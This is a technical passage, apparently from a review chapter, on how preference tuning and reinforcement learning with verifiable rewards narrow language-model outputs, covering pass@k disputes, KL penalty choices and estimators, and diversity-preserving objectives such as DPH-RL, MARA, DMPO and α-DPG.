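Preference tuning could narrow a model's outputs even with a perfect training algorithm if people prefer familiar text. Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that annotators tended to favour responses to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the responses were matched on correctness.

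People's preference for typical text would act like the reward for log-probability discussed earlier. If the reward includes a bonus of $\alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, the optimum under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ raises each reference probability to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, which widens the probability gaps between equally good answers. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because a reward model that learns people's preferences perfectly also learns their preference for typical text.

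Matching responses on correctness rules out correctness as the reason annotators prefer likely text, but they may still prefer it for other reasons, for example because it tends to be clear and fluent. The effect on variety would be the same, but the remedy would differ, since few people want a model to write less clearly.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a prompt called verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model asked for a single answer tends to return the most typical one, but asking for a distribution makes it write out alternatives.

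*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested whether the probabilities add anything to asking for all the answers at once. The table gives the percentage of possible answers that the models covered when they could list up to 100 answers to simple questions.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for all answers, in the user's message | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| Also ask for probabilities, in the user's message | 93.8 | 87.2 |
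| Ask for all answers, in the system message | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt, in the system message | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Asking for probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the other, but the plain request in the user's message worked better than the original verbalized sampling prompt with both models. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for many answers in one response. These were factual questions, so the result may not carry over to jokes or stories.

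The prompt's success suggests that some collapsed models can still produce many answers that they rarely give when asked for only one. It isn't evidence that typicality bias caused the collapse, since a model narrowed by its training updates could also list alternatives when asked.

### Pass@k and the dispute over RLVR

For tasks with a checkable answer, researchers often compare checkpoints by pass@k, the proportion of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of passing is

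$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In practice, researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ of those answers would include a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@4 is $1 - 1001/1820$, or 0.45. The average over all problems is the model's score.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves seven of them 80% of the time and never solves the other three.

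| Samples per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 56% |
| 4 | 34% | 70% |
| 16 | 81% | 70% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 70% |

The trained model is far better for a user who wants one answer, but the base model overtakes it at 12 samples.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across maths, code and visual reasoning. Their maths comparisons used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. RLVR models were ahead at small $k$, but base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR counterpart by about 9 points at $k = 128$. In one of their training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

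They read the models' answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved, because a model might reach the right number through faulty reasoning. The base model had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lower entropy after training might also explain the crossover, so they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model was still behind at large $k$, so less randomness in the sampling is only part of the cause.

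A KL penalty did not help either. With $\beta = 0.001$, pass@1 was about the same as without a penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. This does not obviously follow from the formula for the optimum, and results from one value of $\beta$ don't establish what a stronger penalty would do. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still eventually outperformed the trained model.

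Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new ones. In their tests, the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces (distillation) scored higher than its base model at every $k$ they tested.

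But supervised training doesn't always widen coverage. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, by Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), found that pass@1 improved during supervised fine-tuning while pass@k fell rapidly, and that reinforcement learning did not restore it. The results probably differ because traces from a stronger model can contain methods the student lacks, while training on a narrow set of solutions mainly makes the student repeat them.

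Other researchers dispute the claim that RLVR can't go beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result, and *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar argument for a curriculum, in which the order or difficulty of the training material changes as the model learns.

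If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a single group of eight answers will probably miss the solution, just as it would miss a rare token. But 100 such groups have a 55% chance of including at least one correct answer, which training can then reinforce. Training on easier, related problems first could also raise the success rate on the hard one. A short run can therefore lose coverage where a longer or better-organised run would gain it, so a crossover in one set of checkpoints doesn't establish a general rule about RLVR.

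Whether a problem appears unsolvable also depends on the number of samples. A low pass@64 can mean that the model has become very unlikely to solve a problem but still can. If the trained model in the example solved each of its three hardest problems once in 1,000 attempts on average instead of never, 64 samples would include a solution to a given problem only 6% of the time, compared with 63% for 1,000 samples.

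Pass@k also doesn't measure how varied the correct answers are. A model that solves every problem with one memorised method scores 100% at every $k$, but a count of distinct correct solutions would reveal the collapse.

### How few tokens RLVR appears to change

*Sparse but Critical* compares the base and trained models token by token, whereas pass@k compares finished answers. The paper measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position in responses written by the trained model. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and at most $\ln 2$ (about 0.69).

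Most positions barely changed. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024, divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO and at more than 98% with SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed far more positions.

These few changes had a large effect on accuracy. When the base model wrote the answers but took fewer than 4% of its tokens from the SimpleRL model (about 38 different tokens per answer), its accuracy rose from about 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Replacing about 5% of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices brought accuracy back down to about 8%.

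At the positions that changed clearly, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL. Few of these top choices had started with a probability below 0.01 (see the frequency-rank section). The paper describes RLVR as selecting among likely tokens instead of introducing new ones, but says the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still matter for reasoning.

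This is good evidence about where the accuracy gains come from, but weak evidence that the tail survives. If a token with probability 0.001 disappears and the other tokens absorb its share, Jensen–Shannon divergence rises by only about $0.5 \times 0.001 \times \ln 2$, or 0.00035. Even if rare tokens with a combined probability of 5% all vanish, the divergence is about 0.018, far below the paper's threshold of 0.1 for a clear change. A model could therefore lose most of its tail at every position and still appear almost unchanged by this measure.

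The main analysis also applied top-p truncation before comparing the distributions, which removes much of the tail from both. The paper repeated the comparison with estimates of the full distributions and found the same sparsity, as expected from the arithmetic above. Because every text came from the trained model, the comparison also gives little weight to contexts in which the base model would have used a word that the trained model avoids. A fairer test for lost tokens would also include texts written by the base model and compare the probabilities of rare tokens as ratios.

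### When the loss matters

If a problem has one right answer and the user draws one sample, variety among final answers consists of mistakes, and losing it is an improvement. The important measure is therefore how much variety remains among correct outputs. Karouzos and colleagues compared the fall in diversity across all outputs with the fall among correct ones. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the overall fall also appeared among correct programs. The figure was 57–64% on maths and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as a length limit.

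These shares depend on how diversity is measured. On MBPP, another set of programming problems, only 38% of the fall in diversity measured with ordinary embeddings came from correct programs becoming more alike. Yet the average structural difference between two correct programs, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think. This loss may not matter to a user who needs any working program, but it should matter to one who wants several independent implementations to check against each other.

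Repeated sampling depends more directly on variety. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Part of this difference arose because Think had few errors left to correct. A fairer comparison is between two Olmo models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems with single samples. The one whose correct answers were twice as diverse gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. Even with voting, though, Think was more accurate than the base model on GSM8K, so a model's lack of variety is a reason to draw fewer extra samples from it but not necessarily a reason to choose a more varied model.

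The best checkpoint can also change with the number of attempts. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems with one attempt, and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%. A team that has a reliable test suite and can run 16 attempts per problem should compare checkpoints at 16 attempts.

Collapse is more dangerous when people treat agreement between samples as a sign of confidence. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, voting reduced accuracy for nearly every Olmo 3 checkpoint. The most common answer was often the misconception. If a model gives the same wrong answer 16 times, those answers reflect its narrow distribution and are not independent evidence.

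A model's own probabilities can mislead in the same way. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, answers with a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of earlier models, notes that pre-trained models are often well calibrated but may lose this calibration after RLHF. Anyone who uses probabilities or agreement between samples to decide when a person should check an answer needs to retest these measures after each training stage.

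Lost variety is hardest to dismiss as the removal of mistakes when the task is open-ended writing. On the story-writing task, the effective number of different stories among 16 outputs, measured by the Vendi Score, fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both Think and Instruct. The Vendi Score treats similar texts as partial copies, so two texts with a cosine similarity of 0.9 count as about 1.2 texts. The judge model still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. A trained model is probably the better choice for a reader who wants one story, but it might not be for a magazine that wants 16.

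Collapse also matters when language models are used in place of human participants in research. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* discusses proposals for this use, which would require models to reproduce the differences between individuals. A model that always gives the most common opinion could not do this.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts and that this threatens human creativity in the long term. For its main example, the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", it reports that responses from different models fall into two clusters.

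*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three central results of the original hivemind paper. Several methods of grouping the metaphors failed to find the two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to the baseline for similarity, which used responses to unrelated prompts. Two descriptions of the same tea will resemble each other more than a tea description resembles a recipe, even if two people wrote them independently. Against a stricter baseline, much but not all of the reported similarity disappeared. Changing the prompt also reliably increased measured diversity, contrary to the original paper's claim that such remedies were inadequate. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind exists.

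Their objection about the baseline applies to checkpoint comparisons too. An earlier checkpoint answering the same prompt is a much better baseline than unrelated text, but it may have too much or too little variety itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* defines collapse relative to a target set of outputs and finds that some models are more varied than their target. For the tea merchant, a reasonable target would be descriptions of the same teas by several human copywriters. If the base model's descriptions vary more than the copywriters' do, losing some variety during training may be an improvement.

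## Changing the training objective to keep rare but good outputs

Reinforcement learning can lose a good output because the objective does not favour keeping it, or because training never reaches the objective's optimum. Changing the objective addresses the first cause, and some changes also help with the second. Changes range from adjusting one setting to replacing reward maximisation entirely.

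### Choosing the KL coefficient

The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives a starting value for $\beta$. A reward gap of $\Delta$ between two outputs multiplies their odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose the tea merchant doesn't trust reward differences of 0.1 or less, and wants them to change the odds between two descriptions by at most a factor of ten. Then $\beta$ should be at least $0.1/\ln 10$, or about 0.043. At that value, a gap of 0.5 still changes the odds by a factor of 100,000, so clearly bad descriptions almost disappear.

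With a pass/fail reward, $\beta$ only determines how many wrong outputs remain. If the reference model is right 1% of the time and the target is 99%, the odds of a correct answer must rise by a factor of $99 \times 99 = 9{,}801$, and any $\beta$ below $1/\ln 9801 \approx 0.11$ achieves this. In theory, then, a fairly strong penalty barely reduces accuracy.

A KL penalty can protect coverage, but it can also greatly reduce the improvement in pass@1 from training. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check automatically. The starting model had a pass@1 of 55.3% on 200 held-out problems. GRPO (in the Dr. GRPO version) raised this to 70.0% without the penalty, but only to 60.7% with $\beta = 0.1$. Pass@256, which reflects coverage, was 86.5% before training,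 87.0% after training with the penalty and 81.0% after training without it.

The optimum can't explain this loss of accuracy. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the odds of a correct proof by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a problem that the starting model solves once in 1,000 attempts should be solved 96% of the time. The 200-step run must have ended far from that optimum, at least on new problems. A strong penalty therefore seems to slow learning as well as change the optimum. The penalty did protect coverage here, unlike the one in Yue and colleagues' run, which was 100 times weaker, although the model and task were different.

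Other experiments also favour small values when accuracy is the only goal. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, used 0.01 to train a model to write database queries, because above 0.02 the model no longer outperformed one trained with DAPO. The formula is best for ruling out values that would make the target too narrow. A team then has to train with several of the remaining values and weigh accuracy against the diversity of correct outputs.

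### What the software computes as the penalty

A language model has far too many possible outputs for anyone to compute the KL divergence exactly, so training software estimates it from sampled tokens. If $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, the two common estimators are

$$K_1 = -\ln \rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln \rho$$

Both estimates equal the KL divergence at that position when averaged over the policy's samples. The software can subtract either estimate from the reward, treating it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that, of these four combinations, only subtracting $K_1$ from the reward gives the correct gradient on average when the samples come from the current policy.

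Suppose the reference model gives "delightful" and "tannic" a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy has drifted to 0.9 and 0.1. $K_1$ is 0.59 for "delightful" and −1.61 for "tannic", so subtracting it from the reward gives the rare word a bonus. $K_3$ is 0.14 for "delightful" and 2.39 for "tannic". Subtracting $K_3$ penalises the rare word about 17 times as heavily as the common one, which pushes the policy further from the reference model. The table gives the average change in the logit for "tannic", with the step size and $\beta$ both set to 1, beside the behaviour Shah and colleagues observed when training language models.

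| Estimator and placement | Push on "tannic" | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | +0.20 | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| $K_3$ in the reward | −0.20 | Collapsed |
| $K_3$ in the loss | +0.40 | Stable |

Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. With $K_3$ in the reward, accuracy collapsed partly or completely at every value of $\beta$. They suggest that bias and high variance caused this, and the example shows that the bias can point in exactly the wrong direction. $K_1$ in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds only noise, whatever the value of $\beta$.

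$K_3$ in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, trained stably, but its average gradient is that of a *forward* KL divergence at each token. $K_1$ in the reward gave better accuracy. For the Qwen model at $\beta = 0.05$, the relative improvement over $K_3$ in the loss averaged 6% on maths and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For the Llama model, the improvement was 16% on maths and 4% on the sciences. In both stable configurations, smaller $\beta$ gave higher accuracy.

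These comparisons measured accuracy, not variety. In the example, $K_3$ in the loss pushes the missing word's probability back up twice as hard, so it might keep more rare tokens despite its lower accuracy. Anyone who copies a value of $\beta$ from another project should also check which estimator that project used and where it was applied.

### Rehearsing what the model already does well

Li and colleagues' method, DPH-RL, applies a forward penalty only to prompts that the starting model already answers reliably. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt eight times. Prompts that it nearly always gets right go into an easier set and the rest into a harder one. The threshold was six correct answers for Llama and seven for Qwen. On the harder set, the model trains with the usual clipped policy-gradient loss, without a KL penalty to restrict its search for better answers. On the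 easier set, it trains without a reward, and a divergence term with weight $\eta$ pulls it back towards stored correct answers from the starting model.

With forward KL, this term amounts to imitating the stored answers. A second version uses Jensen–Shannon divergence. The starting model can generate the stored answers once, so there is no need to run a reference model during training.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on database queries. Bird is the collection it trained on, Spider is a different collection of queries, and the last column averages six maths benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. All figures are percentages.

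| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward and reverse KL did equally well on Bird. On tasks outside the training data, the forward version kept the model's maths ability, while the reverse version lost more of it than GRPO did. When Li and colleagues trained on maths instead, the forward version again had higher average pass@k than the reverse version, by 4.8 points for Llama and 2.4 for Qwen.

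Every method in the table still had a lower pass@16 on Bird than the starting model. Applying both losses to all the training prompts raised pass@16 to 76.6%, above the starting model, but lowered accuracy with one answer to 57.4%, below GRPO. Li and colleagues recommend putting a prompt in the mastered set only if all eight of its answers are correct, and storing all eight. With that set, which contained 692 prompts, or 8% of the data, accuracy with one answer was 61.4% and pass@16 was 73.5%.

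Rehearsal protects only what the stored answers contain. A set of 692 prompts with eight answers each has 5,536 answers, and a word that the model uses in one answer out of 10,000 would be missing from such a set 57% of the time.

### Paying more for rare correct outputs

A different way to protect variety is to keep the KL penalty and change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues call their version MARA, for mode anchored reward augmentation. It sets a threshold for a good output and picks an anchor $z$, the good output in the batch that the reference model finds most probable. Every good output $y$ then gets the reward

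$$\bar R(y) = R(z) + \beta \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

and the other outputs keep their original rewards. If the anchor is 60 times as probable as a rare tea description, the rare one earns an extra $0.01 \times \ln 60$, or about 0.04, at $\beta = 0.01$. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum cancels the reference probabilities, so the target gives every good output the same probability.

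The change also affects the path of training. Subtracting the reverse KL penalty leaves a good output with a total reward of a constant minus $\beta \ln \pi_\theta(y)$. The reference model's probability cancels, so the bonus depends on how rare the output is under the *current* policy. If sampling noise makes one good description rarer, its reward rises, which tends to push its probability back up. Equal pass/fail rewards do not have this corrective effect.

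*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a similar reward from the goal of maximising the entropy of a model's final answers. The gradient is the same as if each answer received a reward equal to its surprisal, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the total probability of all the texts that lead to that answer. An answer with a probability of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6. On its own, this reward would also encourage rare mistakes, so it needs to be combined with a correctness check, as MARA does with its threshold.

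Inverse probability scaling, the remedy from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, is steeper. It divides each reward by the outcome's probability. If the update treats the scaled reward as a fixed number, the gradient for the logit of outcome $i$ becomes

$$r_i - p_i \sum_j r_j$$

In the earlier example with a common correct token (probability 0.50), a rare correct one (0.05) and a wrong one (0.45), the gradients are now 0, 0.9 and −0.9. At first, all the probability the wrong token loses therefore goes to the rare correct one. The average update is zero once each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, which here means an even split between the two correct tokens.

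Inverse scaling makes the training signal noisy, because the rare token appears in only one draw out of 20 and then receives a reward of 20. When an outcome becomes ten times rarer, inverse scaling multiplies its reward by ten, while surprisal adds only 2.3. Estimating probabilities by counting answers in a group can also be inaccurate, since an answer that appears once among eight samples is assigned a probability of 1/8 even if its true probability is 1/1000. Rewards of this kind can't help an output that doesn't appear in any sample.

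Giving all good outputs equal probability isn't always desirable either. If a checker accepts one clean proof and 1,000 padded variants of it, MARA's target gives the clean proof less than 0.1% of the probability. MARA suits tasks that have a modest number of distinct solutions or a strict threshold.

GX-Chen and colleagues got mixed results. When the task was to output either 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to give the two answers nearly equally often, with either direction of KL penalty. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with one reward model and scored it on creative questions with another. The table includes RLOO, a method related to GRPO that compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

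| Model | Second reward model's score | Variety of phrases | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the highest scores and the most varied phrases, but the outputs of both versions varied less in meaning than the starting model's. The counts in the last column have standard errors of about 0.25, so the only notable difference is the forward version's lead over RLOO, which is about twice the standard error of the difference. In a test on models that propose drug molecules, MARA found about 4% more distinct high-reward molecules than an established method at the lower of two reward thresholds, but their structures were not consistently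 more varied.

### Matching proportions within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a term to GRPO's loss instead of altering the reward. Its method, DMPO, takes the outputs in a group and gives each a target share that depends on its reward $r_i$ and a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}$$

It then computes the policy's share $q_i$ for each output from the average log-probability of that output's tokens, and adds the mean of $(p_i - q_i)^2$, weighted by $\lambda$, to the loss.

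Suppose a group has two correct answers and two wrong ones, and $T = 1$. The target share is 0.37 for each correct answer and 0.13 for each wrong one. Suppose also that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.9 and 0.6 for the correct answers, and 0.8 and 0.7 for the wrong ones. The policy's shares are then 0.30 and 0.20 for the correct answers, and 0.27 and 0.23 for the wrong ones. The less probable correct answer is furthest below its target, so it gets the strongest upward push.

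The paper's conclusion that a perfect match would make the policy sample outputs in proportion to $e^{r/T}$ doesn't follow, because the shares use averages per token. For two outputs of 100 tokens each, a perfect match at $T = 1$ would turn a reward gap of 0.1 into odds of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000:1, instead of the intended 1.1:1. Outputs with equal rewards and lengths would still become equally probable, so the method can preserve variety among them, but it strongly favors the higher-reward output when rewards differ.

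The DMPO experiments used problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal. The main score compares a solution's quality with that of a standard solver's solution and gives 0 to invalid ones. DMPO scored 43.9% on problems in text form and 43.1% on problems shown as images, against 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 44.5% for DMPO and 42.5% for GRPO. GRPO's responses shrank to under 200 tokens, while DMPO's stayed at around 400.

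These scores are good evidence that DMPO produces better solutions, but they don't measure how much its outputs differ. DMPO's entropy was also lower than GRPO's. The paper describes this lower entropy as "structured diversity", but confirming that would require counting distinct solutions.

### Training towards an explicit target

Distribution matching starts from the question of what the finished model should output. With a pass/fail check $v(y)$, which is 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for the rest, a natural target is the reference model with its failures removed:

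$$p(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,v(y)}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the share of the reference model's outputs that pass. Of all the distributions that always pass, this one is closest to the reference model, as measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Training towards it with the distributional policy gradient (DPG), the method behind the long tail in Khalifa and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, repeats four steps:

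1. Sample outputs from a proposal distribution, which is usually the current policy.
2. Run the check on each output and compute its probability under the reference model.
3. Divide the target probability by the proposal's. The result is the output's weight.
4. Make outputs with a weight above 1 more probable and those with a weight below 1 less probable.

When the current policy supplies the samples, the update follows

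$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - 1\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

which reduces the forward KL divergence from the target to the policy. REINFORCE has the same form, with the advantage in place of the bracket. ($K_3$ in the loss also has this form, with the reference model as the target and single tokens in place of whole outputs.)

Suppose the tea merchant's reference model writes a common acceptable description 60% of the time, a rare acceptable one 1% of the time and unacceptable ones otherwise. $Z$ is then 0.61. After some training, the policy almost never writes the rare description.

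| Output | Target | Policy now | Weight | DPG factor | REINFORCE advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, acceptable | 0.984 | 0.900 | 1.09 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Rare, acceptable | 0.016 | 0.001 | 16.4 | +15.4 | +0.10 |
| Unacceptable | 0 | 0.099 | 0 | −1 | −0.90 |

REINFORCE treats the two acceptable descriptions alike, but DPG pushes the rare one about 155 times as hard as REINFORCE does. If the rare description later rose past its target to 5%, its weight would fall to 0.33, and DPG would make it less probable even though it passes the check, which REINFORCE would not do.

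The large weight is also the method's main weakness. The policy draws the rare description once in 1,000 samples, so most batches do nothing to raise its probability and an occasional one raises it very sharply. Khalifa and colleagues steadied training by keeping a separate copy of the model as the proposal and replacing it only when the estimated distance to the target had fallen. Kruszewski and colleagues avoided the second copy by capping the weight at 10. In this example the cap would reduce the weight from 15.4 to 10, which would slow the rare description's recovery but leave the target unchanged, because the weights are near 1 when the policy is close to the target.

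$Z$ has to be estimated for every prompt. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated it from just four outputs per prompt, and found no clear benefit from using 128 outputs prepared in advance. If the reference model never solves a problem, $Z$ is zero and the target is undefined, so this approach can't teach solutions the reference model lacks.

Forward KL also penalises failures only lightly. A policy that reproduces the target's proportions but fails the check 10% of the time has a forward KL divergence of only $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11. If the check is easy to run, the user can discard failed outputs afterwards. Otherwise, plain reward maximisation may be better.

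A simpler way to approach the same target is to sample from the reference model once, discard the failures and fine-tune on the rest. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this rejection sampling also minimises the forward KL divergence to the target. However, it wastes samples when the reference model seldom succeeds, and the fine-tuned model can overfit the fixed set of texts.

### Trading accuracy against coverage

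In 2023 Go and colleagues extended DPG to a whole family of divergences. Kruszewski and colleagues use one branch of this family, α-divergences, in a method they call α-DPG. It replaces the DPG factor with

$$\min\left(\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right)$$

and subtracts the average of this quantity over the other outputs for the same prompt. At $\alpha = 0$ this is DPG with a cap. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 the divergence approaches reverse KL and the method behaves like REINFORCE. In the merchant's example, the rare description's weight of 16.4 shrinks to about 4 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and to 1.003 at $\alpha = 0.999$, where it's practically the same as the common one's.

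The table gives their results on the 200 Lean problems. The last column is the entropy of the choice of earlier theorems that the proofs used.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Entropy of theorems used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
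| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 3.16 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 2.85 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

Raising $\alpha$ increases accuracy but reduces coverage. GRPO and α-DPG with $\alpha = 0.999$ turned many problems of medium difficulty into easy ones, but left other problems with no correct proof in 256 attempts. At $\alpha = 0.25$, only three problems became unsolved in this way. On one problem the team examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof all 16 times.

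With 200 problems, the trend across the whole range of $\alpha$ is more trustworthy than any single row. For example, $\alpha = 0.96$ looks like the best trade-off because it nearly matches GRPO's accuracy and solves ten more problems, but moving to 0.97 loses nine of those ten, and such a small change should hardly matter. The setting $\alpha = 0.25$ also beats GRPO with a strong penalty by only 1.3 points of pass@1 and three problems at pass@256. All of these results come from one starting model and one type of task.

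### Is reverse KL to blame?

*Beyond Mode Collapse*, Kruszewski and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL, while GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the target distribution.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. If a reference model writes two correct proofs with odds of 60:1, Kruszewski and colleagues want the trained model to keep those odds, and their target distribution preserves them. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the same target collapsed because it gives one correct proof a low probability. The two groups also mean different things by the direction of KL. GX-Chen and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, compare penalties for moving away from the reference model, while Kruszewski and colleagues compare ways of approaching a fixed target.

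GRPO code usually puts the $K_3$ estimator in the loss, where its gradient at each token is that of a forward KL penalty. A GRPO run that collapsed despite this penalty is therefore not evidence against a reverse KL penalty.

The Lean experiments offer the best evidence against reverse KL. The target was the same for every value of $\alpha$, yet coverage fell as the divergence moved towards the reverse direction. But $\alpha$ also controls how much a failed proof matters. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence splits into two parts:

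$$D_\alpha(\pi, p) = \frac{1 - s^\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} + s^\alpha D_\alpha(\pi_{\text{correct}}, p)$$

Here $s$ is the policy's success rate and $\pi_{\text{correct}}$ is its distribution over correct outputs. The first part measures failure, and the second measures wrong proportions among correct outputs. For a policy that fails 10% of the time, the first part is about 0.14 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and about 100 at $\alpha = 0.999$. When $\alpha$ is near 1, training therefore puts little weight on proportions, much as it does when $\beta$ is tiny. The experiment changed both the direction of the comparison and the weight on variety.

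The run with $\beta = 0.1$ supports GX-Chen and colleagues. It used a reverse KL penalty and kept about as much coverage and variety as α-DPG did at low $\alpha$, so reverse KL doesn't destroy diversity when it has enough weight. Their own experiment with the answers 1 and 2 also supports their view, since both KL directions usually collapsed with ordinary rewards and both worked with MARA. That test is not decisive, because MARA changes the updates as well as the target, and a bonus for currently rare answers could prevent collapse even if the original target didn't cause it.

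Li and colleagues' results suggest that the direction of the KL penalty matters most on tasks the model wasn't trained on. Forward and reverse penalties tied on Bird, the training task, but the forward penalty did far better on maths. The source of the text used to compute each penalty may explain this more than mode-covering does. A reverse penalty is computed only on what the policy currently writes, whereas their forward penalty keeps training the model on answers it wrote before fine-tuning.

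*Beyond Mode Collapse* contributes little to the dispute. Its method, DMPO, replaces forward KL with a squared error, which has no forward or reverse direction. A version with Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 38.6%, almost the same as GRPO's 38.4%.

Kruszewski and colleagues propose starting with a low $\alpha$ and raising it during training, which could separate the two remaining explanations for the loss of variety. If the finished model kept more variety than one trained at the high value throughout, the path of training would explain much of the loss. If both models ended up equally narrow, the more likely cause would be that the best solution the network can represent under that divergence is itself narrow.

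## Changing the updates or the sampling to protect rare tokens

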